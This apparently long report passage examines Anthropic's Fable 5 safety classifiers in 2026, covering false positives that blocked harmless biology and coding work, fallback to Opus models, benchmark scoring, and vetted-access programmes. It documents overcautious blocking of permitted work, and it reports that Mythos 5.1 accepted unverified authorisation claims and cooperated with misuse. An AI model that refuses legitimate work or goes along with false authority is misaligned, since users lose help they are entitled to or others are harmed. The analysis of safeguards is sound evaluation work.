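On 10 June, a spokesperson acknowledged to The Register that the safeguards were too stringent. Claburn reported that the company was working to reduce false positives for biological research.

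Anthropic confirmed that the problem was real but didn't immediately answer The Register's request for the number of refusals. In August, it reported that a new classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, which suggests that most of the earlier ones were avoidable.

### What a screenshot can show

A screenshot of the notice is good evidence that a switch happened but much weaker evidence of the cause, because the classifiers also process files, search results and memory that the screenshot doesn't show.

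This may explain why Famulare's greeting was blocked. He reported that the session contained no code from his project, no tool calls and no files. But Claude may load memory and standing instructions at the start of a session, and a disease modeler's could well be full of biology. The block would still be a false positive, though one triggered by that material rather than the word "hello", and other users could send the same greeting without being blocked.

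To separate these explanations, Famulare could send the same greeting from a fresh account with memory off, then add his usual settings one at a time until the fallback returned. To test whether "cancer" alone triggers the classifier, he would also need to compare two prompts that differ only in that word.

Screenshots also don't show how often something happens, because people post surprising failures and not the sessions that went well. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users worldwide. If only 10% of 18 million had tried Fable 5, and one in 1,000 of those had met an absurd fallback, 1,800 people would have had something to post, and a page of complaints would look much the same if the rate were ten times higher.

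### Why the system card reported a refusal rate of 0.01%

According to the system card, Fable 5 declined 0.01% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects when Anthropic tested it with the classifiers and the switch to Opus 4.8 both on. This rate seems impossible to reconcile with the complaints.

The prompts covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, describes a previous version of the test in more detail. That version had 6,000 handwritten prompts on subjects that included biological and chemical weapons. If ordinary questions about cancer set off Fable 5's classifiers in June, harmless questions about biological weapons should have set them off too.

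The most probable explanation is that Anthropic didn't count an answer from Opus 4.8 as a refusal. The system card defines the rate as the share of harmless prompts that the model "declined to engage with" and doesn't explain how the test scored a fallback, but a rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose one of the 16 areas covered biological and chemical weapons, all areas had the same number of prompts, and the classifiers flagged every prompt in that area. If each flag had counted as a refusal, the rate would have been at least 6%.

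Opus 4.8 declined 0.35% of the harmless prompts when Anthropic tested it directly. If its answers counted toward Fable 5's results, applying that rate to one-sixteenth of the prompts gives an expected refusal rate of about 0.02% of the total, close to the 0.01% reported for Fable 5. Mythos 5, which ran without the safeguards, declined 0.03%. The difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is within the margin of error, so the classifiers added no refusals that this test could detect.

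The 0.01% figure therefore leaves out most of the complaints. It measures how often users get no help at all, and the people posting screenshots had usually received an answer, but from the wrong model.

The test also used single messages about sensitive subjects. It had no résumés, long programming sessions or laboratory software with years of accumulated files. The rate applies only to the API without a system prompt. With a system prompt nearly identical to the one in Anthropic's app, Fable 5 declined 0.49% of the prompts, the same as Opus 4.8.

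The choice of prompts can greatly change such a rate. For Opus 4.6's system card, Anthropic also wrote a harder set of harmless prompts in English, with elaborate justifications and academic framing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 0.09% of the ordinary set and 8.50% of the harder one, while Opus 4.6 declined 0.68% and 0.04%. Judged on the ordinary set alone, Sonnet 4.5 would seem less likely to decline a harmless question, but the harder set suggests the opposite for users who explain at length why they are asking, as a medical student might.

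### How independent testers scored the model

The fallback also caused trouble for organisations that compare AI models, because Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions meant for Fable 5 and others got no answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how four of these organisations handled the problem in June.

| Evaluator | How often the safeguards acted | How it scored the affected tasks |
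| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% of tasks in its main index | Counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score |
| Vals AI | Nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions | Published one score with Opus 4.8's answers and one with every refusal as a failure |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | Reported the tasks Fable 5 did alone separately from the full set |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Not measured | Declined to run its verified tests |

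ARC Prize's reason was Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, not the classifiers. ARC Prize keeps its test questions private so that no developer can train on them, and it didn't want Anthropic to retain them.

The scoring method mattered much more on narrow tests than on broad ones. On the Vals Index, a composite of economically useful tasks, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with Opus 4.8 as a fallback and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved it from second place to 94th.

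The difference of about 38 percentage points between the GPQA scores comes entirely from questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the safeguards must have blocked at least that share of the questions. These are exam questions with known answers, so nearly all the blocked requests were harmless, though Anthropic blocked many of them on purpose.

Both scores are accurate, but they apply to different products. The higher one is for an app that falls back automatically, and the lower one is for software whose developer forgot to set up a fallback. Neither measures the underlying model's scientific ability.

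Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, gives more direct evidence of how switching models affects performance. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. On tasks that Opus 4.8 took over, sometimes halfway through, the pass rate was 17.6%. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap of about five points is only a rough measure of the loss from switching. The evaluators reported a combined rate of 22.0%. A simple average with 35% of tasks diverted would give about 21%, so they must have counted or weighted the tasks differently.

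Collecting these results took extra work because Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who saved only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with all of them, including those Opus 4.8 wrote.

Evaluators could measure Fable 5's abilities well on tasks that no classifier flagged, so *Claude's Benchmark Problems* goes too far in concluding that the safeguards made it impossible to measure the model's abilities directly. The article's more serious objection is that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score that includes them may be out of date within weeks, as happened in July.

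### The new classifier in July and the BridgeBench result

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the extra cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had warned would flag routine coding and debugging more often. The best available measurement of the effect comes from Mercor, a recruiting and AI evaluation company that tested Fable 5 before its June launch and again after its return.

The software tasks in Mercor's APEX-SWE benchmark involve either connecting systems or diagnosing faults. In Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable 5 solved 65.5% of the tasks (± 6.2 points) on its first attempt, and Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%. In July, Fable 5 scored 54.8%, a drop Mercor attributed to the new classifier. Its scores on Mercor's tests of other professional work hardly changed.

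If the July margin was similar, a fall of 10.7 points is slightly more than chance would usually produce. If Opus 4.8 solved 45.3% of the tasks it took over and Fable 5 still solved 65.5% of the rest, about half of the tasks would have had to go to Opus 4.8 to bring the average down to 54.8%. The real share could be smaller if switching models partway through a task itself made failure more likely, or if the classifier mostly flagged tasks at which Opus 4.8 is especially weak.

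BridgeBench, another coding benchmark, reported a far larger fall in Fable 5's debugging score, from 86.2 to 25.9. The two scores rule out some explanations, but they can't be used to measure false positives without knowing how many tasks there were, how many the classifier blocked, what score a blocked task received, and whether the tasks were the same both times.

The drop from 86.2 to 25.9 would mean the classifier blocked about 70% of the tasks, assuming the score is an average out of 100, the tasks didn't change, blocked tasks scored zero, and Fable 5 did as well as before on the rest. If Opus 4.8 had answered the blocked tasks, it would have had to do very badly on them for the score to fall that far. That seems unlikely, since it solved about 44% of Mercor's fault-finding tasks, which were hard enough that Fable 5 solved only 69.7%.

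Refusals counted as failures, or a change in the test, therefore explain BridgeBench's figure better than the model having become bad at debugging. If refusals were the cause, the score is still relevant to developers whose software has no fallback, but it would greatly exaggerate the loss for people using Claude Code with automatic switching. Mercor's figure of ten points is a better guide for them.

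Mercor's second test is the closest thing to a replication, and it supports the direction of the BridgeBench result but not its size. Another July result fits Mercor's better than BridgeBench's. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported on 7 July that Fable 5 led that benchmark, solving 29.1% of tasks to a standard that also satisfied a judge of design quality, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.8. Without the judge, Fable 5 solved 46.5%, behind GPT-5.5's 56.8% but ahead of Opus 4.8's 39.8%. There was no June score to compare, so the test can't show how much the classifier lowered Fable 5's score, but a model that had lost 70% of its debugging ability would have struggled to lead the benchmark.

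### Measuring false positives in one's own work

A company can't use any of these figures to predict how often Fable's safeguards will interrupt its own staff. A hospital software firm might see ten times the average rate, and a law firm almost none. Either could estimate its rate by testing a sample of its own requests.

The sample should be random and come from all past work, including sessions in which nothing went wrong. Complaints alone can't give a rate, because they leave out the requests that succeeded. Each request also needs its full context, since an old file or a stored instruction may trigger the block. Anthropic will normally keep the prompts on its servers for 30 days, so a company with confidential records should remove names or write realistic substitutes.

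Two people should then label every request without knowing whether the classifier blocked it. Three labels are enough:

- harmless, and Anthropic means to allow it
- harmless, but in a group that Anthropic blocks on purpose
- rightly blocked

The first two groups should be kept separate because they call for different responses. The first contains mistakes worth reporting to Anthropic. A company with many requests in the second should look at the verification programmes or use a different model for that work.

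The next step is to run the sample through the API with fallback off, so that every block produces a refusal, usually with a category. Turning fallback off also prevents requests from skipping the classifier after an earlier request in the same conversation has moved to Opus 4.8. Running each blocked request a few more times will show whether it is blocked consistently.

Suppose a hospital software firm tests 200 sessions with 2,000 harmless requests. The results in this table are invented.

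| Type of request | Harmless requests | Blocked | False positive rate |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Ordinary programming | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Fixing security flaws | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Health questions | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| All | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |

The overall rate of 2.5% doesn't represent anyone at this firm very well, because its programmers would hardly notice the safeguards while its security staff would have one request in ten blocked. If the 50 blocks fell in 20 of the 200 sessions, the rate by session would be 10%. With so few sessions, the true rate by session could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%.

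Small samples can also make a safeguard look perfect. Endor Labs saw no blocks in 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks in June, but the true block rate could still have been as high as 1.5%. As a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials is the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no blocks. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. If staff use several languages, each needs a separate count because rates can differ. Opus 4.6 declined 0.37% of harmless prompts in English and 1.09% in Arabic.

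The last quantity is how much each fallback lowers the quality of the answer. It's the hardest to measure, because nobody outside Anthropic can see what Fable 5 would have written in reply to a blocked request. The best substitute is to give both models similar tasks that don't trigger the classifier and have someone grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The choice of tasks matters a great deal, since Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 20 points on APEX-SWE in June but by only about four on Senior SWE-Bench's stricter measure.

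Suppose the firm finds that Fable 5 succeeds on 80% of the matched tasks and Opus 4.8 on 70%. Without a fallback, the firm would lose about 40 successful answers from the 50 blocked requests (50 × 0.8). With a fallback, each of the 20 affected sessions moves to Opus 4.8 at the first block and stays there. If that puts 100 requests on the weaker model, the firm loses about 10 successful answers (100 × 0.1). Half of those losses come from requests that no classifier would have blocked, so switching back to Fable 5 manually could recover some of them.

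The firm should keep the sample and rerun it whenever Anthropic changes the model or its classifiers. In September, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 on Ruby on Rails web development tasks and remarked that "it does security work now". But *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the version released in November, still warns that the safeguards send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. A rerun would show the firm whether the classifiers still divert one in ten of its security staff's requests.

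## Narrowing the safeguards and admitting vetted users

Anthropic can reduce the burden its broad safeguards place on legitimate users in two ways. It can train a more precise classifier, which helps people like the patient with a blood test, whom the rules were never meant to stop for long. It can also exempt users it has vetted. A virologist needs an exemption because even a perfectly accurate classifier would block virology for as long as Anthropic's rules require it.

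### The August update to the biology classifier

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier for Fable 5. Its development began with a rewritten constitution that described harmless uses in detail.

For example, one person might ask why their antibody level is high after a vaccination, and another might ask how a virus could evade those antibodies. A rule that covers the whole subject of viruses and antibodies doesn't distinguish between these questions. The classifier can treat them differently if the rule allows people to ask about their lab results.

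Anthropic asked experts to comment on the rules before it generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Getting criticism early is useful because a mistake in the rules can affect thousands of training examples. Finally, Anthropic checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors should be able to get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

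The new classifier reached Anthropic's apps and developer platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. So for a time, Fable 5 could answer a question on one platform while an Opus model answered the same question on another.

Complaints continued after the change. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, that the overblocking had become a running joke, and quoted an observer who quipped that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

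### What the 85% figure leaves open

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

An 85% fall in fallbacks on harmless requests is different from an 85% fall in all fallbacks. Suppose 10% of the fallbacks at launch came from researchers whose requests are still blocked. If fallbacks on the harmless requests fell by 85%, the total would fall by only 76.5% (0.9 × 85%). For the total to fall by 85%, fallbacks on the harmless requests would have to fall by about 94%.

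Neither description covers the requests that the classifier should catch but doesn't. Anthropic published no false negative rate with the update, and without one, it's hard to tell a better classifier from a more lenient one. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, each classifier receives the same 10,000 biology requests, 500 of which should be blocked under the policy.

| Classifier | Requests flagged | Flagged correctly | Missed |
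| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| At launch | 9,000 | 500 | 0 |
| More accurate replacement | 1,350 | 500 | 0 |
| More lenient replacement | 1,350 | 300 | 200 |

Both replacements cut fallbacks by 85%, and most users couldn't tell them apart. Anthropic illustrated the update with a diagram in which the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moves towards the dangerous end, but a diagram of the lenient classifier would look much the same.

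Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. That is plausible, because the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier rather than just moving a threshold. But the word "generally" allows for some misses, and outsiders don't know how many. FAR.AI's test of Fable 5, which covered biological weapons, took place in July, so it provides no evidence about the new classifier.

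Anthropic's older classifiers for biological weapons might still catch some missed requests, but probably not dangerous research that looks ordinary. A useful test would measure the share of requests for such research that the launch classifier and its replacement each catch, both when the requests are plainly worded and when they are disguised. Anthropic could publish those shares without revealing the rules or the threshold.

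### Why biology requests go to Opus 5

Users whose biology requests still fall back should get better answers than they did in June. Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 for these requests by August, and Anthropic considers it better in all areas.

Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic judged Opus 5's abilities differently in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it thought Opus 5 was weak enough at long research projects to need only safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's. In cybersecurity, it gave Opus 5 its own fallback, so when a user asks Opus 5 to write an exploit or carry out a penetration test, Anthropic may pass the request to Opus 4.8. Many of Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests would therefore end up with Opus 4.8 even if they went to Opus 5 first.

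*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 fall back less often than those to Fable 5. So a programmer whose requests to Fable 5 keep falling back in the middle of a task might do better to choose Opus 5 from the start.

Opus 5 is also well behind the Mythos class in hacking. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests. The weaker model is therefore an acceptable substitute only if Anthropic is comfortable with what it can do alone, however large the gap between the two.

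### Fable 5.1 and the search for vulnerabilities

Fable 5.1, whose system card is dated 1 September, has the same biology safeguards as before but narrower ones for cybersecurity. Anyone can now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still redirect requests to write exploits, run penetration tests or search for flaws in compiled programs (binaries).

The July rules treated a flaw as high risk if only Fable 5 could find it. Anthropic has dropped that exception for source code, so the classifier's decision no longer depends on an estimate of what other models could have found. Anthropic probably distinguishes source code from binaries because developers have the source code of their own products, while someone attacking commercial software often has only the binary. The distinction is imperfect, since attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders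 can.

Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, on average. In the same announcement, it also called this a 60% reduction in false positives. But it attributed part of the drop to the new permission to search for vulnerabilities, a rule change that can reduce interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate than before.

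The 60% reduction is relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards, which since July had included the classifier that flagged more routine coding. If that classifier had raised interventions by 50% (an invented figure), a 60% cut would leave them at 60% of the June level, because 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The system card makes the more modest claim that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

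Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the remaining blocks lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the five-point gap. For Fable 5.2, released in November, the gap on a scientific test was much smaller, 74.6% against 75.3%. Because the tests are different, we can't tell from these figures whether the safeguards improved between the two versions.

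To limit distillation, Anthropic added a technical restriction that doesn't rely on a classifier, so harmless questions can't be misclassified as attacks. New API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, a combination that distillers had used to extract that reasoning. The restriction does break some legitimate software, and Anthropic expects it to affect a small number of customers' integrations once it covers every account.

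### Other models and the position in December

Anthropic says it matches safeguards to each model's abilities. For example, it found the cheaper Sonnet 5 much weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking and gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

However, the cheaper models get the broader blocks as they improve. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, so a biologist can no longer avoid such blocks by choosing the newest Opus model. Opus 5.5's test results help explain why it has these classifiers. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a protein design test, above Mythos 5.1's 79.1%, and 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, above Mythos 5.1's 61.7%.

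In December 2026, flagged requests from the main models go to the following substitutes.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

All these models block attempts to extract their reasoning, with no substitute.

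Little has changed for biologists since August, and Anthropic still doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. It also tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even for Fable 5.2. In October, a month after promising 60% fewer interventions, it wrote that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

Anthropic says it is reducing false positives for Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by taking into account "a range of account trust signals". A user with a good record might then face fewer blocks without applying for a formal exemption. Anthropic doesn't name the signals, so users can't tell what would help them or challenge a signal that counts against them.

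### From Project Glasswing to three levels of access

A trusted access programme can check what a classifier can't, such as a penetration tester's identity and employer, and then relax the classifiers for that user's account.

Anthropic's first programme of this kind for Mythos models was Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company extended it to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. The export controls in June made users' nationality matter as much as their work. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, and the company said it was working with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad.

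Alongside Glasswing, the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security professionals Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, but no Mythos model. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced a single programme with three levels of access. All three include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models.

A summary on a Korean forum for machine learning developers, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains how the levels differ. Defense Access covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply for it. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and other simulated attacks, and is open only to organisations. The third level is Specialized Access. At each higher level, the classifiers block less, and Anthropic requires more proof of identity and stronger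 security.

The security requirements matter because Anthropic vets a person or an organisation, but the model responds to whoever is using the account. Anyone who stole a vetted tester's API key, the code that software uses to log in, would also get the tester's exemption. Defense Access users therefore have until 15 December to stop using API keys and adopt a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key.

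Members also have to accept closer monitoring. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a French trade report, says they get fewer filters in exchange. The October rules made data retention compulsory, but by the time of Mythos 5.2 Anthropic was letting eligible members who already had zero data retention keep it until its new monitoring system was ready.

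That monitoring matters more once the classifiers are relaxed, because the model doesn't always refuse misuse on its own. In alignment tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, and more willing to cooperate with misuse. For example, Mythos 5.1 may believe a vetted tester who falsely says that a bank has approved an attack on its network.

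The exemption doesn't cover Fable, so a vetted user has to choose a different model to benefit from it. Mythos 5.2 is one option, at the same standard price as Fable 5.2.

### Access for biologists

Biologists waited longer to be admitted. Anthropic's plan for them at launch became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled the program's first participants by the time it announced Fable 5.1.

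The programme is for organisations that use the models for their own internal, professional research and development. Members get biology safeguards designed for that work, while safeguards in other fields stay on. A vaccine company could therefore ask Mythos about virology, but a request for a browser exploit should still trigger the cybersecurity classifier. The programme began with Mythos 5.1 and now also covers Opus and Sonnet models.

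Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, a common early step in developing a drug, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly 50% of them worked, whereas Anthropic puts the typical rate in protein design at 10% to 15%. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but its safeguards redirect molecular design to Opus 5, so unvetted biologists may be missing out on this higher success rate.

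The same result is a reason to be careful about whom to admit, and the public evidence on the dangers is limited. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the system card for Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outside testers a near-final version to examine for some other dangers. The review argues that independent checks are especially important here because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and was less confident in its conclusion than before. An independent assessment would also help organisations that join the programme decide how closely to supervise their staff's use of the model.

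### People without an institution behind them

Vetting tends to favour established institutions. A large security company has a registered name, a client list and staff to fill in forms, and it can apply for any of the three levels. A freelancer can't get Red Team Access, however skilled or experienced. Biology has a similar problem. The help page directs organisations to the Life Sciences Verification Program, and a researcher between jobs has no organisation to name.

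Anthropic has used institutional status as a test elsewhere. Its *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted plan for laboratories, but applicants must be principal investigators (the scientists who lead research groups) or hold an equivalent position at an academic or nonprofit institution. Junior researchers can join only through the head of their lab. The company's separate grants of up to $50,000 in credits per project are open to any researcher.

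Anthropic has good reasons to prefer organisations for the riskiest work. It can check a company's registration and contracts, and the company could lose its business if an employee misuses the model. A freelancer is harder to check and can more easily reapply under another name. But an established employer may still have bad intentions, as Anthropic's concern about state weapons programmes implies.

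Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers much of what a lone researcher does. Anthropic also offers some defenders the results of its strongest models without giving them access to the models. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review, but it requires an enterprise plan.

Two days after it expanded the verification programme, Anthropic (2026) began offering free, regular scans to open-source projects, and models and on-site engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. It said these defenders had the expertise but were severely short of resources.

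For a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, a free scan may be more useful than access to Mythos, since it takes less time and requires no vetting as a security professional. A scan doesn't help a freelance penetration tester, whose job is to show a client that an attack works. That tester still has to find an organisation that can apply for Red Team Access, or use models that block the request.
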